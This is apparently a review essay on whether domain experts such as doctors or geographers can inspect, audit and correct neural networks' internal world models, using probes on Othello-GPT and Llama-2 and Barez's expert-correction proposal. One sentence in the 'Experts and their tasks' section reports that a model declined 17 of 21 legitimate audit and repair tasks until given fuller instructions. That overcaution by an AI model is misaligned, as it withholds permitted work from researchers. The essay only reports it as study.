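# Can domain experts inspect, audit and correct the internal world models of neural networks?

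## World models, domain experts and the three tasks

A neural network's world model is its internal representation of whatever produced its data, such as a game board, a city's streets or a patient's condition. To count as a world model, the representation must allow a simple calculation to recover the state of that thing. Networks often form world models without being explicitly trained to. For example, Othello-GPT learned to represent the board of the game Othello from lists of moves alone.

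Most knowledge of these representations comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what networks learn and why they behave as they do. The people who do this work are mainly machine-learning researchers. They can find a network's representation of a chess position or a disease, but a chess master or a doctor is better able to notice when it is wrong. Those experts rarely know how to inspect a network. Can they read its world model, check it for errors and bias, and get the errors fixed?

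### How a network holds information

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and passes on a new list. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a typical layer as computing σ(Ax + b), where x is the incoming list, A and b hold weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, most commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero. For example, a single unit with inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and an added constant of 4 computes 1 − 3 + 4 = 2 and passes on 2. If the sum were negative, it would pass on 0.

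That 2 is an activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. To see what a network represents about one patient, an expert therefore has to read its activations. Changing how the network handles all patients requires changing its weights.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of a language model, describes it as "the model's running state for that token". One part of each layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. A final step turns the finished vector into a probability for every token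 that could come next.

The network is trained to predict the next token in a text. The developers' software compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows, adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody gives the network a board, a map or a theory of disease. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

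### A definition

People who argue about whether neural networks have world models mean different things by the term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experimenters can test and illustrates it with a robot vacuum cleaner.

The world W is the living room, including the robot somewhere in it. The observation function α maps the room to a camera's photograph of it. A network f takes the photograph as input and sends commands to the robot's motors. We can split f at a middle layer into f₁, everything before the split, and f₂, everything after it. Then f = f₂ ∘ f₁, which means that f₁ runs first and f₂ runs on the result. The activations at the split are the only input to f₂.

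Next take a floor plan with a dot on it for the robot. This simplified world is M, and there are two ways of placing the dot. A person standing in the room can measure where the robot is and mark the plan, ignoring the carpet and the furniture's color; that procedure is φ. Or one can take the photograph, run the first half of the network, and apply a readout g to the activations. If both routes put the dot in the same place wherever the robot happens to be, the network contains a world model:

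φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. Li and colleagues treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behavior, with rules of thumb perhaps explaining the rest.

Both g and φ have to be simple, because otherwise every network would satisfy the definition. One could pick any g and define φ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and the equation would hold even for a network with random weights. Requiring φ to be a sensible floor plan is not enough if g is unrestricted. A sufficiently complex g could contain its own vision system and locate the robot from any activations that preserved the photograph's contents. Its success would show only that the photograph contained enough information and that the first half of the network had not destroyed it.

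So g must come from a small class of functions fixed in advance, such as weighted sums of activations or the values of single units. Restricting φ is harder because nobody can describe a living room mathematically, let alone a patient. Li and colleagues settle for functions a person can reasonably understand, a class they admit is vague. In practice, φ is often a person applying labels. For a chess position or an X-ray, the person qualified to do this is a domain expert, so experts are part of the definition even before any auditing begins. Someone also has to choose M beforehand, so a test of this kind can confirm that a network represents the robot's position but cannot list what else it represents.

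A representation can meet the definition so far and still be trivial, so the definition includes further conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple readout could recover M directly from the raw input. For example, the state of a swinging pendulum has two dimensions, angle and speed. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, five successive readings of the angle alone already contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. Finding such a copy inside a network that received those readings would therefore not show that the network had learned it. One check is to feed the same inputs through a random function and see whether a readout from its output does as well.

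A world model is *emergent* if no simple readout could get M from the network's output. If the engineers had trained the network to output the vacuum cleaner's coordinates, a representation of those coordinates in a middle layer would not count as emergent. This use of the word is unrelated to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

Neither condition establishes that the network uses the representation. One part of the activations might hold a perfect floor plan while the second half of the network reads only the other part. A world model is *causal* if its state determines some aspect of the output. We can test this with an intervention, changing the activations during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues did this with a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer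 was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when they held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The unit does not fully determine the next character, so this world model is causal but not complete. Li and colleagues think complete world models may be possible for synthetic tasks such as modular arithmetic but are unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT.

Two of their remarks matter for repair. They compare a transformer's residual stream to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from, so reading a world model may take only one layer, but changing it may take edits at several. They also expect world models in general-purpose systems to be *local*, operating for some inputs and not others. For example, a medical world model that a researcher finds using neatly written case notes might not operate when a patient describes the same illness in a chat window.

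### Simulators and lookup tables

The definition covers the present state of the world but not the effects of actions. Much of AI uses "world model" differently. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines world models as internal simulators of an environment's structure and dynamics, and finds no consensus on what they fundamentally are. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) lists three kinds of product under the name: renderers, which output pixels; simulators, which output physical states; and planners, which output actions. Engineers build these models deliberately, so they already know where to find them.

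The simulator sense is arguably closer to the origin of the idea. As Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed a scale that helps to separate the senses, and Melanie Mitchell illustrates it with the solar system in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. The lowest level is a lookup table of stored answers. The next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun, followed by an orrery, a clockwork model that also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. The highest is a gravitational simulator, which can also predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier. The world model that Li and colleagues define is a map. An expert who found it perfect would learn that the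 network represents the position correctly, but little about whether it can work out what follows from a move.

A system can behave accurately without having a world model. A program could reproduce every board update in tic-tac-toe from a table of all possible move sequences, but it would be odd to say that the table contained a model of the game. Neural networks can do something similar. Freeborn recounts experiments from 2017 showing that ordinary networks can fit completely random labels without error, which they can only do by memorizing, and that the same kind of network generalizes well when the labels are meaningful. A network can therefore score well on familiar cases either by memorizing them or by learning something that generalizes. The difference shows when the cases change, which is when a doctor most needs to know what the system is relying on.

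### Experts and their tasks

A domain expert knows the subject a network models but need not know how networks work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) distinguish domain experts from developers, who can alter a network, and from policymakers, who want to know whether it complies with the rules. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a list of pixels is of little use. Current interpretability tools don't suit domain experts because they require a deep understanding of model internals and specialized software, and most need access to weights that companies often keep private.

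An expert's potential contribution is easiest to see when a network makes a mistake that looks silly once pointed out. Mitchell describes a skin-cancer classifier that rated photographs containing a ruler as more likely to show malignant lesions, because the two had tended to appear together in its training data. A dermatologist could object to this without any training in machine learning.

To *inspect* a network is to read out what it represents on a given input, such as where the vacuum cleaner's activations put the dot for a particular photograph. To *audit* it is to check its representations systematically enough to say which errors or biases are present and which are absent. An auditor who reports that the dot jumps across the room near mirrors must also be able to say that it does not jump near windows, which no number of correct dots in other places will establish. To *correct* the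 network is to change it so that the mirror error is gone in all relevant cases and nothing else has suffered. In practice, a system may do one of these tasks but not the others. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, gave small simulated clinical networks to the language model GPT-6 Astra without tools. It found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, until a fuller instruction removed the refusals.

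### A doctor who corrects the model

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 8, 2026) is the most explicit proposal for letting domain experts inspect, audit and correct models. Barez imagines a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis and doubts its answer. She asks why. The explanation, drawn from the model's activations, is that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group and fits the other symptoms. But she knows this patient belongs to a narrow group in which iron deficiency presents differently. She says so in ordinary language, and the system changes the model's weights so that it won't repeat the mistake with her or anyone else.

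The conversation would rely on a second language model, the investigator, which answers questions about the first model's activations, and on an agent that chooses among the available tools. Barez explains the mechanism with a different complaint, that a patient's hair color has influenced a recommendation about surgery. The agent turns the complaint into a question, "Is hair color influencing this decision?", and sets the required answer to "No". The system then measures how far the investigator's actual answer is from "No", traces that gap back through the investigator to the medical model's weights, and adjusts those weights until the answer changes. Afterwards, it asks the question again on test cases.

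A "No" at that stage is weak evidence on its own, because the edit adjusted the weights until the investigator said "No". The influence might be gone, or it might have moved to somewhere the investigator cannot read. Barez therefore adds tests of the model's behavior on varied patients, a check of its general abilities, and a search for proxies for age, such as date of birth.

Finding the right thing to change is no easier. A unit that responds to "patient age 72" might be detecting age, risk factors, or just numbers above 50. If it detects risk factors, suppressing it to correct an age bias will also remove legitimate judgments about risk. Much of the agenda is about avoiding such mistakes. The first three of its eight research questions cover forming hypotheses about what the model is doing, locating the parts responsible and testing the hypotheses. The fourth covers explaining the result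 in the expert's language, and the fifth and sixth cover intervening and verifying the intervention. The last two deal with hallucinations and with whether corrections survive hostile prompts and further training.

Barez proposes to judge an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, and counts it as a failure if it makes them trust a wrong answer. This standard is sensible, but it assumes that the expert is right. In another of the paper's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the paper's fix is to steer it toward jet lag. But jet lag does not make people short of breath. A doctor would more likely worry about a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more probable. A permanent edit in favor of jet lag would have made the model worse for every later patient with those symptoms. Barez does acknowledge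 that experts disagree, that a model could absorb their blind spots, and that separate corrections might combine to create a new problem.

No complete working system exists yet. Barez writes, "This is a proposed research agenda, not a finished system", and the evaluations it proposes, on models with deliberately planted defects, have no results yet. The Foresight Institute's 2026 page on the project, *Fazl Barez*, also describes the system as future work: "We will build an agentic interpretability system". In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues, including Barez, described surgical repairs to networks as "not yet fully practical".

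Whether it could work depends on facts about networks and about people that researchers have mostly studied one at a time. For the iron-deficiency exchange they come to this:

- Is the assumption decodable, so that a simple readout can recover it from the activations?
- Does the network use it in reaching the diagnosis, or does it merely sit there?
- Do the network's own units line up with the doctor's, or does "iron deficiency" correspond to some mixture that medicine has no word for?
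- Is there one coherent model of the disease behind the answers, or a heap of separate rules of which this is one?
- Has anybody covered enough of the network to say what other faulty assumptions it contains, and which it does not?
- Will a doctor who reads the explanation understand it well enough to catch the mistake?
- Can someone then repair the model for all the patients concerned without harming the rest?

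## Decoding boards and maps from a network's activations

Before a chess master or a geographer can check a network's world model, someone has to decode it from the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a known fact from the activations. The probe is the readout g in the definition above. Researchers have used probes to recover whole game boards from networks trained only on lists of moves, and rough maps of the world from networks trained only on text. The evidence for the boards is strong, but the maps need more careful interpretation because much of the geography was already in the words.

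### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a network trained on lists of Othello moves represents the state of the square E6. We run it on thousands of unfinished games and save the activations at one layer after the last move of each. A separate program replays the moves and labels each saved activation with E6's state as black, white or empty. We fit the probe to most of these pairs, keeping the network's weights fixed, and test it on the rest.

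A linear probe has one list of weights for each possible answer. Stacking the lists gives a matrix W, and the probe computes

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation. Multiplying by W gives each answer a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total.

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, x = (2, 1, −1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0.5, 0.5) for "black", (0, 1, 0) for "empty" and (−1, 1, −1) for "white". The score for black is 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the scores for empty and white are 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 67% for black, 24% for empty and 9% for white, so the probe's answer is black.

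If E6 really is black, training raises the 67% by adding a small multiple of x to the weights for black and subtracting smaller multiples of x from the other two lists. With a step size of 0.1, the weights for black change by 0.1 × (1 − 0.67) × (2, 1, −1), which raises black's score on this activation from 2 to about 2.2. Over many thousands of steps, the weights settle on whatever pattern separates black from white in all the games, if there is one.

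Subtracting the weights for white from those for black gives the direction (2, −0.5, 1.5) in activation space. The farther an activation lies along this direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to black relative to white. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the network represents the fact along a straight line. A nonlinear probe adds a layer, computing softmax(W₁ReLU(W₂x)), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It can decode more complicated arrangements, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network.

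### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times in a game. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but one has to replay the game to find out who holds them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the network learned only to predict the next one. Its training data did not include the rules or the board's layout, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version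 trained on the roughly 140,000 human championship games available, the rate was 5.17%.

To rule out memorization, the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which eliminated a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen.

Then they probed the network's activations for the state of the board. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes did better, but their error never fell below 20%, and it was about 27% even on an untrained network with random weights, because a random calculation still preserves some traces of the moves. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7% at the seventh layer, but never below 25% on the untrained network. If they had tried only linear probes, they might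 have concluded that the network didn't represent the board.

A more powerful probe could work out the board from the moves by itself. If this one had, it should have done about as well on the untrained network, but there it barely improved on the linear probe. The trained network had done most of the computation needed to recover the board, gradually, across its layers. The probe's error was 11.3% after the first layer, fell steadily until the seventh, and rose to 4.6% at the last.

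### Mine and yours

The result seemed to conflict with the popular idea in interpretability that networks represent concepts as directions. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) resolved this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels. Using the same trained network, they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the player whose turn it is. In their tests, linear probes reached about 75% accuracy with the old labels and 99.6% with the new ones, slightly better than nonlinear probes with the old labels. Always choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

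A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation, a, is 1 when the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Another, b, is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when a and b have the same sign, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both mean black, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both mean white. No straight line separates the two pairs. Any line with both black points on one side also has their midpoint, (0, 0), on that side. But (0, 0) is also the midpoint of the white points, so at least one white point is on that side too. A nonlinear probe can still decode the colour by computing ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b), which is 2 for black and 0 for white, whereas a probe for "mine" only has to read a.

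The relative labels also suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" can use the same calculations on every turn. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some parts of the attention mechanism collect information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's. They also found a previously unreported linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped.

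This network represented the board almost perfectly, but not in terms of black and white, which an Othello player inspecting it would naturally have looked for. A linear probe for black and white would have been wrong on a fifth to a quarter of the squares, and the player might have wrongly reported that the network represented the board poorly.

### Other networks and other games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Llama-2, on Othello games. When trained on all the synthetic games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. This shows that learning to predict legal moves does not depend on one architecture.

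Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's and measured how well the results matched. The similarity was often high, for example 93.1% between GPT-2 and BART. But they did not compare the activations with the true board, and two similar models can share the same mistakes, so this is weaker evidence about the board than the high scores suggest. They also made these comparisons with models trained on only 20,000 games, which still made illegal predictions on roughly a quarter to a third of synthetic positions. Yuan and Søgaard call their results stronger evidence for the Othello world model than the probes, but the probes are more informative about whether the board is right.

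*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam Karvonen extended the Othello findings in 2024 to a language model trained on chess games. Karvonen also found that the model estimated the players' skill, although the moves were not labelled with it. A chess master might well want to know this, since a model that adapts to weak players could suggest weak moves.

Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network on more than two million simulated hands of poker, a game in which some cards are hidden from each player. A linear probe on the network's activations identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, with about 80% accuracy, and a nonlinear probe reached about 98%. A probe for the player's chance of winning, given that the other players' cards are hidden, produced estimates that correlated with the simulated odds at 0.59. These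 figures are hard to judge because the main results include no untrained network for comparison. The rank of a hand follows from cards that appear in the input, and the probes did best in the earliest layers, so the nonlinear probe may have computed much of the rank from the cards itself.

### Checks on the probe

A probe may score well because of what the network learned or because of what the probe itself learned. Comparing the network with an untrained one is one way to tell which. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another, called a control task. For a probe that predicts each word's part of speech, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears, so that "bank" might always be a 7. The network can't have learned these labels from ordinary text, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which word has which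 label. A score of 97% on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network if the probe also scores 95% on the random labels, and much stronger evidence if it scores only 60% on them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

The definition of a world model requires a simple probe, which also limits how much the probe can memorize. But a linear probe misses anything the network doesn't encode linearly, as happened with black and white. It is therefore worth running both linear and nonlinear probes and looking at where they disagree.

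### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Geography is a harder case because no rule generates it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, Meta's family of language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations.

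With A as the table of activations, one row per place, and Y as the true coordinates, the probe's weights W minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error. The second penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of the places it was trained on, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average location scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

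The R² on held-out places was 0.881 for the smallest Llama-2 (7 billion weights) and 0.911 for the largest (70 billion). The largest model scored 0.864 for places within the United States, but only 0.359 within New York City. Nonlinear probes added little. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably. A map read from bare place names may therefore be better than the one available to the model in a conversation full of unrelated text.

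Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score highly even if the network had no map. The network might have a separate direction for each country, one for "in France" and another for "in Peru", but no information about where those countries are. The probe could learn the countries' coordinates from its training examples and put every town at the center of its country.

Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes with whole countries left out. The error for a place such as Lyon was the share of other places that the probe put nearer to the real Lyon than it put Lyon itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places from the country being tested. With US states left out it rose from 0.121 to 0.188, and with New York boroughs left out it rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not much better than chance. The probes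 usually put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this "weak evidence" that the network had learned the layout while the probe had memorized how to convert it into degrees, which seems fair. They also compressed the activations so that the probes had a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights. The probes needed few weights to put places in roughly the right order from north to south or east to west, but more to give exact coordinates.

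### The geography in the words

Llama-2's map may not be *learned* in the sense defined earlier, because an equally simple readout might recover the same map from the raw input. Li and colleagues conclude that more work is needed to settle this. Statistics about which words appear together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a map in the activations might have come straight from the data. In 2012, Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh predicted the locations of places in Middle-earth from the words that occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*.

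Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why this works. Let Pᵢ be how often place i appears in text, and Pᵢⱼ how often places i and j appear near each other. They assume that

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the places and C is some function of it. If two names had nothing to do with each other, C would be 1. In other words, how much more often than chance two places appear together depends only on how far apart they are.

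Their proofs concern word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Such a model learns the strongest patterns in a table of how often words occur together. When how often two place names occur together depends only on the distance between the places, these patterns are waves across the map, from slow ones that change once from one side to the other to finer ripples. A linear probe can reproduce longitude by adding these waves in the right proportions. On a two-dimensional map, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as roughly 1/√r, where r is the number of waves, so using four times as many should at least halve it. The exact proofs need evenly spaced places. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically and found similar ones in word embeddings and in a large language model.

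They also found that such patterns are hard to remove. Months form a circle in word embeddings, and the circle survived when they deleted all the co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" are also associated with particular seasons. If geography works the same way, as they suggest, no small set of sentences is responsible for a misplaced town, so an expert could not fix the error by deleting a few sentences.

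*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested the objection by running the same probes on word embeddings of the same places. The figures below are for held-out places. The last column measures how well each probe orders places within a country, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Order within countries (latitude / longitude) |
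|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

About half of the variation can be predicted from the words in the name alone. For example, names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". The Wikipedia2Vec vectors do much better because each belongs to a particular place, which keeps towns with the same name separate. A language model has to work out which place a name refers to.

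An even simpler baseline from Barenholtz weakens the evidence more. It predicts each place's location as the average for places in its country, and its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. An R² near 0.9 on a world map therefore requires very little information about where places are within countries. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse than always predicting the average. With the Americas left out, Llama-2's median longitude error was over 150 degrees. This test is severe, because the probe must extend the map far beyond its training examples and a linear probe cannot represent how longitude wraps around the globe.

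Still, Llama-2 contains more than these simple word associations. Its median error is less than a third of Wikipedia2Vec's. Even Pythia, whose R² is about the same as Wikipedia2Vec's, has half the median error, which suggests that R² is a poor summary of a map. When Barenholtz removed everything predictable from a place's country and fitted new probes to the rest of Llama-2's activations, the score for ordering places within countries improved to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. So the activations held finer information that the world-map probe had largely missed, presumably because the differences between countries are much larger. The R² of 0.864 for places in the United States, which Barenholtz did not reanalyze, also cannot come from knowing the country, although knowing the state might explain much of it.

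The evidence on the "learned" condition is mixed. Averaging Llama-2's own input vectors over the tokens in a name, before any layer has run, gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. This average is in effect a weighted sum of the tokens, so a linear readout of the raw input could in principle do as well. The network's layers supply the rest of the accuracy, but much of what they add seems to be recognition of which place, and especially which country, a name refers to.

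The map can still be useful to a geographer, who mainly wants to know whether it is right. Its origin matters because it suggests where to look for errors. If the map rests on associations in text, it should misplace locations that are associated with somewhere else. The Falkland Islands, for example, are in the South Atlantic but are often mentioned alongside Britain. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind, and a geographer is better qualified to write them than a machine-learning researcher.

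### Where the map is worst

An average score also hides regional differences. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, fitted coordinate probes to many language models and broke down the errors by region. For a model with a billion weights, the probe did badly in Oceania, South Asia and South America, and did best around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Larger models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries. For example, if the error falls from 10 to 4 in one region and from 20 to 12 in another, both regions improve, but the second region's error goes from twice the first's to three times.

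Errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appeared more often in a sample of the training text, although the correlation was mild. A place's population made no difference. Godey and colleagues conclude that a minority of people benefit from the more accurate geography.

A geographer might also object to the choice of places in the test. All these world-map studies use Gurnee and Tegmark's list, which comes from English Wikipedia and includes only places whose pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. Of the places Barenholtz sorted by continent, 3,526 were in Oceania and only 2,406 in Africa, which has more than thirty times as many people. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the list had far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A good "world" score is therefore partly a score for places that readers of English look up. The probe also learns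 from this list, so it may be less accurate in Africa even if the network represents African places as well as others.

Tests of models' answers, rather than their activations, show a less consistent regional pattern. *GPSBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 66.4% for North America and 55.8% for East Asia across 17 tasks with coordinates, but little regional difference in pure calculation, such as finding the distance between two points. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models were consistently worse at reconstructing routes in the Global South. But in *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama3-70B did best on questions about African countries and significantly worse on North America, the opposite of what the researchers expected. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model is biased toward the West in every task. The studies of activations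 also used models from 2023 or earlier, so their regional pattern may not hold for current ones.

The evidence remains weak at the scale of a city. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of writing locations as input and checks whether places with similar representations in a model form coherent regions of London and Los Angeles. When locations were written in a code that gives nearby places the same first characters, Qwen and Gemma produced recognizable but fragmented regions. GPT-OSS did not produce a well-organized map.

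An outsider who cannot see a network's activations can still run a simpler test. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses only the vectors that companies sell for searching and comparing texts. To find a north–south axis, the method takes pairs of places from the far north and far south, subtracts the southern vector from the northern one in each pair, and adds up the differences. Other places can then be ranked by how closely their vectors align with the result. The tests on dates include a control that assigns the example texts to "early" and "late" at random, which should produce no meaningful order. A geographer could run this kind of test without knowing anything about the model's layers. However, it examines only the vector that summarizes a text, and the company's chatbot may represent geography differently.

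### What a score can establish

If a probe does well on new cases, clearly beats probes trained on the raw input or on an untrained network's activations, and fails on random labels, we can conclude that the activations contain the fact in an accessible form, at least for inputs like those in the test. Finding out whether the network uses the fact requires interventions, and Gurnee and Tegmark are careful to leave this question open for their probes.

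High average accuracy per square can still leave errors in many boards. At 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares of an Othello board would be right only about 77% of the time if the errors were independent, and one wrong disc can change whether a move is legal. An expert who needs the complete position should ask for the share of perfect boards rather than the accuracy per square.

If a probe puts a Bolivian town in Peru, the network may have the wrong location, or the probe may have learned a poor conversion from activations to coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes often put countries left out of their training data in the right relative position but the wrong absolute position, and attributed this to the probe's conversion. A geographer who attributed every such displacement to the network would report many errors that the network did not make. It helps to fit several probes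 on different sets of places and check whether they all put the town in Peru.

A bad score shows even less, only that this kind of probe, with these labels, found nothing at this layer. The fact may be absent, or the network may represent it in other terms, as Othello-GPT did with the colors of the discs. Before concluding that it is absent, one should try other layers, a nonlinear probe and other ways of describing the same fact. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) automates part of that search. For places in the United States, its method looks for smooth functions of position that a linear readout of Llama-2-7B can predict, rather than testing only latitude and longitude. Someone must still supply the places and their true locations.

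## Testing whether the network uses what was decoded

A probe can show that a network's activations contain a fact, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe might read each patient's sex perfectly from the activations of a network that recommends treatments, even though the recommendations do not depend on sex. The probe learns from the activations and patients' records, not from the recommendations, so it would score the same whether or not they depended on sex.

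Distinguishing the two cases requires an intervention. Games are the best place to try one because their rules determine exactly what the output should become.

### Editing the Othello board

Li and colleagues, who trained Othello-GPT, took an unfinished game and chose one square, such as E6. They edited the network's activations at the latest move until their probe classified the white disc on E6 as black, then let the network finish its calculation. They did not change the list of moves the network was given. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should now predict moves that are legal with a black disc on E6. Otherwise, it should still predict moves that are legal in the original game.

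Nanda and colleagues used the simplest version of this edit:

x' = x + αp

Here x is the activation, p is the linear probe's list of weights for the state we want, such as "mine", and α sets the size of the change. The three-number probe from the previous section read the activation (2, 1, −1) as black with a probability of 67% and white with 9%. Its weights for white are (−1, 1, −1), and adding twice these to the activation gives (0, 3, −3). The scores for black, empty and white become 0, 3 and 6, and the probability of white rises to 95%. This rise follows from the arithmetic alone. The real test is whether Othello-GPT's predicted moves change, because it makes its predictions without the probe.

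Li and colleagues had only a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction to push along. They used gradient descent instead:

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's prediction is from the altered board. The procedure is like training a probe, except that the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation changes in several small steps.

Both teams scored predictions the same way. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, the average was 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with gradient edits and 0.10 with vector addition. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 therefore means the network listed exactly the legal moves on at least 95% of the boards.

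Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have memorized their legal moves and must have computed them from the edited representation.

Other parts of the representation passed the same test. Gradient edits that erased a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues also took discs that the latest move had just captured and subtracted the direction for "flipped", which should make the network treat them as uncaptured. The errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear but less complete reduction.

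An expert can use these edits to see what a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and colored it by how much the edit lowered the probability of the predicted move. For the network trained on random legal games, the highlighted squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For the one trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would to a strong player. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player might guess the first network's goal from these maps alone. However, a move that captures discs along two lines stays legal if only one line is broken, so editing one square at a time can make both lines look unimportant.

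### Where to read and where to write

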